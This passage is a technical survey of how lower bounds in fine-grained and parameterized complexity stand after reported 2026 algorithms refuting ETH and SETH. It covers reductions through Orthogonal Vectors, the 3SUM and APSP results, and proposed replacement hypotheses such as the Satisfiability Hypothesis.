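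| Chromatic Number | Vertex cover number $p$ | $2^{o(p\log p)}$ | $2^{O(p)}$ |
| Closest String | Radius $d$ | $2^{o(d\log d)}$ | $2^{o(d)}$ |
| Integer programming | Equations $p$ | $2^{o(p\log p)}$ | $2^{o(p)}$ |

Some entries follow from reductions in earlier papers, and Molter proves seven new bounds. Six match the old exponent, and the seventh, for Chromatic Number parameterized by vertex cover number, loses a logarithmic factor.

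FPT ≠ W[1] cannot replace every use of ETH. It implies that the exponent of $n$ in the running time of any k-Clique algorithm must grow with $k$, but not how fast. An $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ algorithm would be consistent with FPT ≠ W[1], although ETH ruled it out.

Other papers still reduce from 3-SAT but assume less about its hardness. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) had a lower bound based on ETH for the problem of finding $k$ variables that, once set, leave a formula with a very simple structure. It now states that a $2^{2^{o(k)}}$ algorithm for this problem would solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n/\log n)}$ time, faster than the new algorithms.

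With this approach, the reduction's running time can weaken the bound. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* gives a reduction that, for any chosen $q$, turns a formula of size $s$ into a problem with a parameter of at most about $qs$ in roughly $2^{O(s\log q/q)}$ time. Under ETH, $q$ could grow as slowly as we liked, which ruled out $2^{o(k)}$ algorithms for the target problem. If the best possible time for 3-SAT is instead about $2^{s/\sqrt{\log s}}$, then $q$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{\log s}\,\log\log s$ to keep the reduction fast enough, and the method rules out only algorithms that take $2^{o(k/(\log k\,\log\log k))}$ time.

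### $k \times k$ Clique

Several of the lost bounds with an exponent of $k\log k$ came from one problem, $k \times k$ Clique. The vertices form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying all $k^k$ choices takes $2^{O(k\log k)}$ time.

ETH implied that this was essentially optimal. The reduction divides the $N$ vertices of a three-colouring problem into groups so small that each has at most $k$ colourings, and makes one row for each group. Each group has about $\log k$ vertices, so $N$ is proportional to $k\log k$. A $2^{o(k\log k)}$ algorithm would therefore solve the colouring problem in $2^{o(N)}$ time, which ETH ruled out but is now possible. If the new bound for sparse formulas were also optimal for the colouring problem, the same reduction would rule out only $2^{o(k\sqrt{\log k})}$ time. The Satisfiability Hypothesis,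 an older conjecture that is still open, rules out only $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ time.

Molter reports that the new algorithms are not known to improve on $2^{O(k\log k)}$ for $k \times k$ Clique in general. A tensor network for the problem has an edge for each pair of rows that contains a forbidden combination, and each edge carries one row's choice, which takes about $\log k$ bits. With $P$ such pairs, the network has about $P\log k$ edge bits, and OpenAI's contraction theorem gives an exponent of order $P\sqrt{\log k}$. This improves on $k\log k$ only if $P$ is $o(k\sqrt{\log k})$, but in a typical hard instance nearly all of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs contain a forbidden combination.

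Szeider therefore proposes as a hypothesis the old lower bound that no deterministic algorithm solves $k \times k$ Clique in $2^{o(k\log k)}$ time. He shows that this hypothesis recovers several of the bounds with a logarithm in the exponent, as well as the bound that k-Clique has no $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$ algorithm. It therefore implies FPT ≠ W[1], but the converse is not known. Expanding an ordinary k-Clique problem into a square grid can make the number of rows as large as the whole graph, so a fast algorithm for the grid problem need not make k-Clique FPT.

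Adopting the hypothesis requires few new proofs, because many existing reductions already use $k \times k$ Clique as an intermediate problem. But there is less evidence for it than there was for ETH in September 2026, since far fewer people have tried to refute it.

### Algorithms on graphs of small treewidth

Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. A tree decomposition covers the graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, arranged in a tree. Both ends of every edge share some bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex are connected in the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth $t$ is the smallest width of any decomposition of the graph. For Independent Set, an algorithm can work through the bags and store the best partial solution for each subset of a bag, which takes about $2^t$ time. Dominating Set needs three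 states per vertex (chosen, already covered, or still to be covered) and takes about $3^t$ time.

In 2011 Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh proved that these bases are optimal if SETH is true. For Independent Set, they turned a k-SAT formula on $n$ variables into a graph of treewidth close to $n$, so a $1.99^t$ algorithm would solve k-SAT in about $1.99^n$ time for every $k$. The new k-SAT algorithms are already faster than that, so the proof no longer rules out a smaller base.

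However, the refutation does not imply a faster treewidth algorithm, because the new running times depend on the total number of vertices, which can be much larger than $t$. With a million vertices and a treewidth of 20, the old method stores about two million entries per bag, while the subexponential bound is far larger. The best base for Independent Set may still be 2 or may be lower, but if FPT ≠ W[1], Molter's result rules out an algorithm that takes $2^{o(t)}$ time with computable thresholds.

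Cygan and colleagues had used Cut & Count to obtain $c^t$ algorithms for many connectivity problems, including Hamiltonian Path, for which the best earlier methods took $2^{O(t\log t)}$ time. The refutation does not affect these algorithms, because they never relied on a hypothesis. ETH had been the reason to think that Cycle Packing, which asks for many cycles that share no vertices, has no such algorithm. Molter's bound now gives reason to think so under FPT ≠ W[1].

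In 2024, Michael Lampis proposed, as a substitute for SETH, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $(2-\varepsilon)^{p}$ time up to polynomial factors, where $p$ is the pathwidth of the graph that joins variables sharing a clause. Pathwidth is like treewidth, but the bags must form a path. Lampis proved this hypothesis equivalent to several optimality claims, including that Dominating Set has no $(3-\varepsilon)^p$ algorithm. SETH implies the hypothesis, so the refutation removed its best-known support. But a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm does not refute the hypothesis, because a formula can have far more variables than its pathwidth.

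## Lower bounds that rested on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

SETH was also the main evidence that certain polynomial-time algorithms are about as fast as they can be. For example, the textbook method compares two strings of length $n$ in about $n^2$ steps, and SETH implied that no method could do it in $n^{1.99}$. The new k-SAT algorithms remove this argument, but they do not make string comparison faster.

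### Hypotheses that fell with ETH

ETH and SETH had several variants, which researchers used when a lower bound had to cover randomized algorithms, approximation or counting. These are the main ones that are now false:

| Hypothesis | Claim | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | For large $k$, k-SAT takes nearly $2^n$ time | The new algorithms take $2^{o(n)}$ time for every fixed $k$ |
| Nondeterministic SETH | For large $k$, even checking a proof that a k-SAT formula is unsatisfiable takes nearly $2^n$ time | The algorithms establish this in $2^{o(n)}$ time without a proof to check |
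| Non-uniform SETH | SETH holds even if the algorithm gets free advice for each $n$ | The algorithms need no advice |
| Quantum SETH | For large $k$, a quantum computer needs nearly $2^{n/2}$ time | A quantum computer can run an ordinary algorithm |
| Randomized ETH | 3-SAT takes $2^{cn}$ time even for algorithms that toss coins and sometimes err | The algorithms work without coins or errors |
| Counting ETH | Counting satisfying assignments takes $2^{cn}$ time | Both algorithms count |
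| Gap-ETH | It takes $2^{cn}$ time to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those where every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses | An exact algorithm also separates these two cases |
| Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis | Max-3-SAT with $O(n)$ clauses takes nearly $2^n$ time | Anthropic's recursion finds how many assignments satisfy exactly $j$ clauses, for every $j$ |

*Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized $k$-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) sets out the non-uniform and quantum versions. Counting ETH is the only hypothesis in the table that is weaker than ETH, and an algorithm that only decides satisfiability might not have refuted it.

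Majdoddin noticed that the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which neither company's paper mentions, was false, and that an old reduction by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane also shows this. A circuit with $O(m)$ gates can check whether an assignment satisfies at least $j$ of $m$ clauses, so with $O(n)$ clauses the problem reduces to 3-SAT on $O(n)$ variables. With one clause per variable, even Majdoddin's improved version of the recursion beats the best earlier Max-3-SAT algorithms only above about $2^{1016}$ clauses.

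### From k-SAT to Orthogonal Vectors

Most of the quadratic lower bounds rely on reductions from a problem called Orthogonal Vectors (OV). The input is two lists of $N$ vectors, each with $d$ coordinates that are 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have inner product zero, meaning that no coordinate is 1 in both. Checking every pair takes about $N^2 d$ steps. The OV conjecture is that no algorithm solves the problem in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, even if $d$ is only a large constant times $\log N$.

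In 2005 Ryan Williams, now one of the three examiners of OpenAI's proof, showed that SETH implies this conjecture. His reduction turns a formula into two lists of vectors:

1. Divide the $n$ variables into two halves, $X$ and $Y$.
2. For each of the $2^{n/2}$ assignments to $X$, write a vector with one coordinate per clause. The coordinate is 0 if the assignment already makes some literal in the clause true, and 1 otherwise.
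3. Do the same for $Y$.
4. Look for an orthogonal pair. A coordinate that is 1 in both vectors is a clause that neither half satisfies, so two vectors are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy the formula.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates this with the formula

$$(x_1 \lor y_1) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor y_2) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot y_1).$$

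If $x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true, the second and third clauses are already true, so the vector is $(1,0,0)$. If $y_1$ is true and $y_2$ is false, only the first clause is already true, so the vector is $(0,1,1)$. These two vectors are orthogonal. The table gives the inner products of all 16 pairs, with the assignments written as 1 for true and 0 for false.

| | $y_1y_2 = 00$: $(1,1,0)$ | $01$: $(1,0,0)$ | $10$: $(0,1,1)$ | $11$: $(0,0,1)$ |
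|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 = 00$: $(1,0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $01$: $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $10$: $(0,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $11$: $(0,1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry is the number of clauses that the combined assignment makes false. The five zeros are the formula's five satisfying assignments.

Since $N = 2^{n/2}$, an OV algorithm that takes $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ time would decide k-SAT in time

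$$\left(2^{n/2}\right)^{2-\varepsilon} = 2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n},$$

up to smaller factors. An $N^{1.9}$ algorithm would give $2^{0.95n}$, for example. The saving would be the same for every $k$, which SETH ruled out. The vectors can also be short. As Meneses Cime explains in an honours thesis, sparsifying the formula first leaves at most $Cn$ clauses, and since $n = 2\log_2 N$, the vectors have at most $2C\log_2 N$ coordinates.

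### An implication in one direction

The reduction turns a fast OV algorithm into a fast k-SAT algorithm. It does not turn the fast k-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic found into anything useful for OV. SETH implied the OV conjecture, but a false statement can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity stressed two days after the announcements. The conjecture is still open, though it has lost its best-known support. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), the best algorithm for $d = c\log N$ takes $N^{2-1/O(\log c)}$ time, so the exponent approaches 2 as $c$ grows.

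Writing OV as a satisfiability problem presents the same obstacle as writing k-Clique as one, which is that the clauses get longer as the input grows. The formula must link the number of each chosen vector to its coordinates, with clauses such as "if the number is 37, then the fifth coordinate is 1". With a million vectors in each list, such a clause has 21 literals.

### Edit distance, longest common subsequence and diameter

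The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, which is 3 for "kitten" and "sitting". The standard method fills in a table with a row for each letter of one string and a column for each letter of the other, which takes $O(L^2)$ time for strings of length $L$. *Beat O(n^2 / log^2 n) for edit distance*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the best known running time as $O(L^2/\log^2 L)$, which William Masek and Michael Paterson achieved in 1980 for alphabets of constant size.

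In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that an $O(L^{2-\delta})$ algorithm for the edit distance of two strings of length $L$, for any fixed $\delta > 0$, would refute SETH. Their reduction takes two lists of vectors and encodes each vector as a short string, so that the strings for two orthogonal vectors have a smaller edit distance than the strings for any other pair. It joins the strings for each list into one long string, padded so that an alignment can match any chosen pair. The edit distance of the two long strings is then below a certain threshold exactly when an orthogonal pair exists.

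Karl Bringmann and Marvin Künnemann found a version that uses only two letters and produces strings of length $O(Nd)$. An $O(L^{2-\delta})$ algorithm would therefore solve OV in about $(Nd)^{2-\delta}$ time, contradicting the conjecture. The same approach works for the longest common subsequence (the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order in both strings) and dynamic time warping (a way of comparing two signals that run at different speeds).

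Graph diameter, the largest distance between any two vertices, has a simpler reduction. The graph has a vertex for every vector and every coordinate, and each vector is joined to the coordinates where it is 1. Two more vertices, $u$ and $v$, are joined to each other and to every coordinate. The vertex $u$ is also joined to every vector in the first list, and $v$ to every vector in the second. Two vectors from different lists are at distance 2 if they share a 1, and otherwise at distance 3, by the route through $u$ and $v$. All other distances are at most 2, so the diameter is 3 if there is an orthogonal pair and 2 if there is none. The graph has $O(Nd)$ edges, so an algorithm that distinguishes diameter 2 from diameter 3 in $O(M^{2-\delta})$ time on graphs with $M$ edges would refute the OV conjecture.

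These reductions are still correct, and the lower bounds now depend on whether OV is hard for some reason other than SETH.

### The support that remains

The reduction from satisfiability to OV works for clauses of any length, but the new algorithms do not. Brunner and colleagues point to an older hypothesis, still open, that no algorithm solves satisfiability with unlimited clause length in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}m^{O(1)}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. This hypothesis implies that OV has no $N^{2-\varepsilon}d^{O(1)}$ algorithm, which is enough for the bounds on strings and diameter. According to the blog post *puzzling evidence* (2015), Backurs and Indyk showed that a subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would solve satisfiability in $m^{O(1)}2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ time, without a limit on clause length. Their proof therefore still gives the lower bound if the older hypothesis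 is assumed instead.

The hypothesis does not support the OV conjecture for vectors with only $O(\log N)$ coordinates. Such vectors come from formulas with $O(n)$ clauses, and Chen and colleagues' chain of extra bits allows these formulas to be solved in subexponential time even if the clauses are long.

Before 2026 there was also evidence for the OV conjecture that did not depend on SETH. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that a fast OV algorithm would speed up two problems that had resisted improvement. One was satisfiability for circuits with $O(n)$ wires. Such a circuit can be converted into a 3-SAT formula on $O(n)$ variables, so this problem can now be solved in subexponential time.

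The other was finding cliques in weighted hypergraphs, where each edge joins $h$ vertices instead of two. A $k$-clique in a hypergraph is a set of $k$ vertices in which every $h$ vertices form an edge. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* gives an algorithm that finds a $k$-clique in $O(n^{(1-\varepsilon_h)k})$ time, and it also speeds up the weighted versions for $k > 2h$.

Some of this evidence survives, because the saving $\varepsilon_h$ may shrink as $h$ grows. A reduction that Chukhin describes turns the search for an $\ell$-clique among $M$ vertices into an OV problem with about $M^{\ell/2}$ vectors and $M^{O(h)}$ coordinates. An $N^{2-\varepsilon}d^{O(1)}$ algorithm would then find the clique in

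$$M^{(1-\varepsilon/2)\ell + O(h)}$$

time. For $\ell$ much larger than $h$, this saves nearly the same fraction of the exponent whatever $h$ is. The new algorithm has no such uniform saving, and for $h=3$ its proved time for four vertices is $O(n^{3.99999})$. If the best possible saving tends to zero as $h$ grows, the OV conjecture is true for vectors with many coordinates.

### Branching programs and larger circuits

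Some evidence for the hardness of edit distance and longest common subsequence does not depend on OV. In 2016 Amir Abboud, Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams derived the hardness of both problems from that of satisfiability for branching programs. A branching program is a graph in which each node tests one variable and the result determines the next node. An input satisfies the program if its path ends at an accepting node. A branching program can be far smaller than an equivalent list of clauses. Testing whether an odd number of $n$ variables are true takes about $2n$ nodes but $2^{n-1}$ clauses.

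The reduction again splits the variables in half, but the short strings now simulate the program. For a program with $S$ nodes, the two long strings have length at most about

$$2^{n/2}\cdot 2^{O(\log^2 S)}.$$

When $S = 2^{o(\sqrt n)}$, the second factor is $2^{o(n)}$. A subquadratic algorithm for edit distance would therefore beat exhaustive search for every branching program up to that size, including those of polynomial size.

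The new algorithms do not refute the assumption that this is impossible. A program with $S$ nodes becomes a 3-SAT formula with $O(S)$ variables and clauses, which the algorithms solve in time $2^{O(S/\sqrt{\log S})}$. The exponent is below $n$ only if $S$ is at most about $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Programs with $n^2$ nodes are far above this limit, which also applies to circuits.

The 2016 paper also explains why small improvements to edit distance are hard to find. According to *Beat O(n^2 / log^2 n) for edit distance*, algorithms that take $O(L^2/\log^c L)$ time for every $c$ would imply that some problem in nondeterministic exponential time has no polynomial-size formulas, which complexity theorists have long wanted to prove. This implication is not evidence that no faster algorithm exists.

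The branching-program reduction does not apply to graph diameter, whose quadratic lower bound still depends on OV. The quadratic bounds are therefore better supported for string problems than for diameter.

### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

Besides SETH, researchers studying exact polynomial running times relied mainly on two conjectures. The first is that deciding whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero (3SUM) takes about $n^2$ time. The second is that finding the distance between every two vertices of a weighted $n$-vertex graph (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) takes about $n^3$ time.

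Neither conjecture followed from ETH or SETH. Researchers had used nondeterministic SETH to argue that no deterministic reduction could derive the 3SUM conjecture from SETH. If no three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, some proof of this can be checked in about $n^{1.5}$ steps. A suitable reduction from k-SAT would turn such proofs into proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, and these would be faster to check than nondeterministic SETH allowed.

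Both conjectures were nevertheless refuted in October 2026, shortly before ETH was. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that solves 3SUM in $O(n^{1.9992})$ time and APSP in $O(n^{2.9995})$ time. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. With all hidden constants set to 1, the 3SUM algorithm becomes twice as fast as the $n^2$ method only when $n$ reaches $2^{1250}$.

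The algorithm computes only a chosen set of entries in the product of an $N \times D$ matrix and a $D \times N$ matrix, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$. It starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith and leaves out the operations used only for the other entries. For $D \le N^{1/18}$ and at most $N^2/\sqrt D$ chosen entries, it takes $O(N^2/D^{0.063})$ operations, fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

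3SUM and APSP both reduce to this task. Researchers designed the reductions to show that the task was hard, but once it turned out to be easier than expected, they gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems. The ETH refutation did not give faster algorithms for OV or edit distance, because the reductions go from k-SAT to those problems. Of the seven long-standing problems that Alman and Vassilevska Williams list in their introduction, only OV and satisfiability with unlimited clause length did not get faster algorithms.

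Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon obtained similar results by a different method. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* gives another subquadratic algorithm for 3SUM, which uses randomness, and disproves the corresponding conjecture for sums of $k$ numbers for every odd $k$.

On November 1, Bill Gasarch published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. The post contains notes he wrote two years earlier about why he believed the 3SUM, APSP and ETH conjectures. He gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He found the second reason more compelling, but he had only the first kind of reason for these three conjectures. He wrote of 3SUM, "I only wish there were a Cook-Levin-type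 theorem for this belief."

After the refutations, Gasarch suggested conjecturing instead that 3SUM has no $O(n^{1.5-\varepsilon})$ algorithm and that APSP has no $O(n^{2.5-\varepsilon})$ algorithm. He added that this might last until AI found an $O(n^{1.499999})$ algorithm. Like the old conjectures, the new ones rest mainly on the failure to find faster algorithms, a weakness he had identified two years earlier.

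### Orthogonal Vectors as a starting assumption

OV comes closer than 3SUM or APSP to having the kind of theorem Gasarch wanted. In 2017 Jiawei Gao, Russell Impagliazzo, Antonina Kolokolova and Ryan Williams proved that an $N^{2-\varepsilon}d^{O(1)}$ algorithm for OV would give faster algorithms for a class of problems. For example, it would give an $O(M^{2-\delta})$ algorithm for every property of graphs with $M$ edges that one can state with three quantifiers, such as "every two vertices have a common neighbour". The class is much smaller than NP, so the theorem is weaker evidence that OV is hard than Gasarch had for P ≠ NP.

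Some lower bounds already start from OV. Mihai Pătraşcu and Ryan Williams showed under SETH that finding a dominating set of $k$ vertices takes about $n^k$ time for every fixed $k \ge 3$. Chukhin notes that the same bound follows from the k-OV conjecture. The k-OV problem is to choose one vector from each of $k$ lists so that no coordinate is 1 in all $k$ vectors.

Zhou instead derives the hardness of OV from a hypothesis by Fang, Li and colleagues about a family of formulas with $n$ variables and polynomially many clauses, each slightly longer than $\log_2 n$. Some of these formulas have exactly one satisfying assignment. The others are made unsatisfiable by changing one redundant clause so that it rules out that assignment. The hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm can tell the two kinds apart in $2^{(1-\delta)n}$ time for any fixed $\delta > 0$. A deterministic algorithm that refuted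 the hypothesis about unlimited clause length would also work on these formulas, so Zhou's assumption is at least as strong as that hypothesis, which already gives the same bounds for edit distance and longest common subsequence.

Chukhin also proves, without any hypothesis, a lower bound for OV on circuits of AND and OR gates with fixed depth, meaning a fixed number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Exhaustive search can be written as such a circuit with depth at most three. For every fixed depth and every $\varepsilon > 0$, a circuit for OV needs at least $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates once the number of coordinates in each vector reaches a fixed power of $\log N$.

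These circuits are a weak model, since they need exponentially many gates just to test whether an odd number of their inputs are 1. The algorithms that refuted ETH, the 3SUM and APSP conjectures and the Hyperclique Hypothesis all use algebra in which many terms cancel, and Chukhin's bound does not rule out a fast OV algorithm of that kind.

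## Hypotheses that can replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most lower bounds derived from ETH need only a slightly weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, propose returning to one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990, nine years before ETH.

### The Satisfiability Hypothesis and Weak ETH

Stearns and Hunt measured a problem's difficulty by its power index, the smallest $\alpha$ (strictly, the infimum) for which an algorithm solves the problem in $O(2^{L^\alpha})$ time on inputs of length $L$. A polynomial-time problem has index 0. A $2^{\sqrt L}$-time algorithm shows that the index is at most 1/2, but a $2^{L/\log L}$-time algorithm shows only that it is at most 1, because $L/\log L$ eventually exceeds $L^\alpha$ for every $\alpha < 1$.

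The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is that satisfiability, with clauses of any length, has power index 1, meaning that for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves it in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time. Weak ETH is that for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time.

Several researchers suggested Weak ETH within days of the announcements. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) originally relied on ETH, but a revision posted on October 27, 2026 uses Weak ETH instead, under the name Almost-ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov had already used the name "Weak ETH" in 2017 for a much weaker claim, that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{n^c}$ time for some $c > 0$, so Brunner and colleagues recommend the name SH.

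The new algorithms contradict neither hypothesis. If an algorithm's exponent is $n/g(n)$, then $g(n)$ is the factor by which it reduces the exponent of exhaustive search. An algorithm refutes Weak ETH only if $g(n)$ grows at least as fast as $n^\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms, $g(n)$ is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ on formulas with $O(n)$ clauses, and slightly smaller in general. The table compares $\sqrt{\log n}$ with $n^{0.01}$, leaving out the hidden constant.

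| Variables | $\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ | $n^{0.01}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{100}$ | 10 | 2 |
| $2^{1{,}000}$ | 32 | 1,024 |
| $2^{10{,}000}$ | 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

A smaller power overtakes $\sqrt{\log n}$ later, but every fixed power does so eventually, whatever the hidden constant.

### Why the two hypotheses are equivalent

If Weak ETH is false, then SH is false too. Splitting the long clauses of a formula of length $L$ turns it into a 3-SAT formula with $O(L)$ variables. The $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ algorithm for 3-SAT that exists if Weak ETH is false then solves the original problem in $2^{O(L^{1-\varepsilon})}$ time, and a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ absorbs the constant.

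Proving the converse requires sparsification, because $L$ can be much larger than $n$. With a fixed $\eta$, the usual $2^{\eta n}$ formulas are too many, since $\eta n$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$. The proof therefore lets $\eta$ shrink as $n$ grows, which increases the number of clauses in each formula. For 3-SAT, Manurangsi uses an older analysis by Chris Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi, in which setting $\eta = 1/r$ gives about $2^{n/r}$ formulas with $O(nr^3)$ clauses each.

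For example, suppose an algorithm solves 3-SAT with $m$ clauses in $2^{m^{0.6}}$ time. Taking $r = n^{0.1}$ gives about $2^{n^{0.9}}$ formulas with $O(n^{1.3})$ clauses each. Since $1.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, the algorithm solves each formula in $2^{O(n^{0.78})}$ time, and all of them in $2^{O(n^{0.9})}$ time. The conversion reduces the saving in the exponent from a factor of $m^{0.4}$ to a factor of $n^{0.1}$, but any fixed positive power of $n$ is enough to contradict Weak ETH.

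A group at UC San Diego extended the calculation to every fixed clause length, so Weak ETH for 3-SAT is equivalent to Weak ETH for 10-SAT, for example. Brunner and colleagues proved matching equivalences for counting and for randomized algorithms. For counting, they used a version of sparsification that produces formulas with no satisfying assignments in common, so the counts add up to the correct total.

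### Rewriting a lower bound

Planar 3-SAT is 3-SAT restricted to formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, using a point for each variable and clause and a line from each variable to every clause containing it. David Lichtenstein's reduction draws an arbitrary formula and replaces each crossing with a small gadget. A formula of size $s = n + m$ has $O(s)$ lines, which can cross about $s^2$ times, so the planar formula has size $N = O(s^2)$.

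An algorithm that solves planar 3-SAT in $2^{\sqrt N/\log N}$ time would, through the reduction, solve ordinary 3-SAT in $2^{O(s/\log s)}$ time, which would have contradicted ETH but is consistent with SH. An algorithm that takes $2^{N^{0.49}}$ time would solve ordinary 3-SAT in $2^{O(s^{0.98})}$ time, which contradicts SH as well. ETH therefore ruled out $2^{o(\sqrt N)}$ time for planar 3-SAT, and SH rules out $2^{O(N^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ time for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

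In general, if a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into an instance whose size or parameter $N$ is at most $s^{b+o(1)}$, then SH rules out

$$2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})} \quad\text{time for every } \varepsilon > 0,$$

up to factors polynomial in the input length. If a proof uses several reductions in a row, their values of $b$ multiply. The reductions may even take subexponential time, as long as it is at most $2^{O(s^\alpha)}$ for some fixed $\alpha < 1$.

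The table gives some of Brunner and colleagues' examples. Except in the last row, $n$ is the number of vertices or points.

| Problem | Size or parameter after reduction | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Colouring | $O(s)$ | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Finding one forest inside another | $O(s\log s)$ | $2^{o(n/\log n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
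| Graph Homomorphism | $O(s/\log s)$ | $2^{o(n\log n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle | $O(s^2)$ | $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Traveling Salesman in $d$-dimensional space | $O(s^{d/(d-1)})$ | $2^{o(n^{1-1/d})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-1/d-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Independent Set, rank-width $k$ | $O(\sqrt s)$ | $2^{o(k^2)}$ | $2^{O(k^{2-\varepsilon})}$ |

In the first three rows, ETH gave different bounds, with $n/\log n$, $n$ and $n\log n$ in the exponent, but SH gives the same bound for all three. Graph Homomorphism asks for a map from the vertices of one graph to those of another that sends edges to edges, and trying every map takes $2^{O(n\log n)}$ time. Under ETH this was essentially optimal, but SH does not rule out a $2^{O(n)}$ algorithm.

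### Approximation

Lower bounds for approximation usually start from the gap version of 3-SAT, in which every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. A theorem by Irit Dinur turns ordinary 3-SAT with $m$ clauses into this version but multiplies the number of clauses by a power of $\log m$. That factor weakened bounds based on ETH, so researchers who needed sharper ones assumed Gap-ETH instead. Under SH, the loss of $\varepsilon$ in the exponent absorbs the factor. SH therefore implies, without a separate gap hypothesis, that no algorithm solves the gap version in $O(2^{m^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time.

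Manurangsi uses this bound for Densest $k$-Subgraph, which asks for $k$ vertices with as many edges between them as possible. The reduction makes a vertex for each assignment to each set of $\ell$ variables. It joins two vertices if their assignments agree on shared variables and together violate no clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the $\binom{n}{\ell}$ vertices that agree with a satisfying assignment are all joined to one another. If every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses, any $\binom{n}{\ell}$ vertices have at most a fraction $2^{-\delta\ell^4/n^3}$ of the possible edges between them, for some constant $\delta > 0$.

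With $\ell$ about $n^{1-\gamma}$ for a small $\gamma$, the graph is small enough to build in the time SH allows. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimum within a factor of $2^{(\log N)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on graphs with $N$ vertices. The earlier version of the paper assumed ETH and ruled out a larger factor, $2^{\log N/(\log\log N)^c}$ for some constant $c$.

The proof needs $\ell$ to be at least about $n^{3/4}$, so an algorithm for 3-SAT that took roughly $2^{m^{3/4}}$ time would remove this lower bound. An earlier reduction by Mark Braverman and colleagues takes only about $2^{\sqrt m}$ time, so it would still rule out polynomial-time approximation within some constant factor as long as 3-SAT takes longer than that.

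Some exact bounds based on Gap-ETH have no replacement yet. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) studies how to connect points by the shortest network, which may include extra junctions. In a fixed dimension $d$, its lower bounds for finding a network within a factor of $1+\delta$ of the shortest are nearly tight under Weak ETH. Gap-ETH would have ruled out an exponent of $o(\delta^{-(d-1)})$ in the running time, and it is open whether any hypothesis consistent with the new algorithms rules it out too.

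### Bounds that SH does not recover

SH does not concern constant factors in the exponent, so it cannot replace SETH. For example, a $1.9^t$ algorithm for Independent Set on graphs of treewidth $t$ would not contradict SH. SH also does not give the quadratic lower bounds for string problems.

For k-Clique, SH recovers only part of the old bound. The reduction from 3-colouring an $N$-vertex graph produces about $3^{N/k}$ vertices, so an $f(k)\cdot n^c$ algorithm for k-Clique would solve 3-colouring in about $f(k)\cdot 3^{cN/k}$ time. If $f(k)$ is at most $2^{k^a}$ for some constant $a$, we can let $k$ be a small power of $N$ and contradict SH. If $f$ grows much faster, $k$ has to grow so slowly that the exponent shrinks by a factor smaller than any power of $N$, so the argument does not derive FPT ≠ W[1] from SH. Molter explains that no implication is known in the other direction either.

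### Rival proposals

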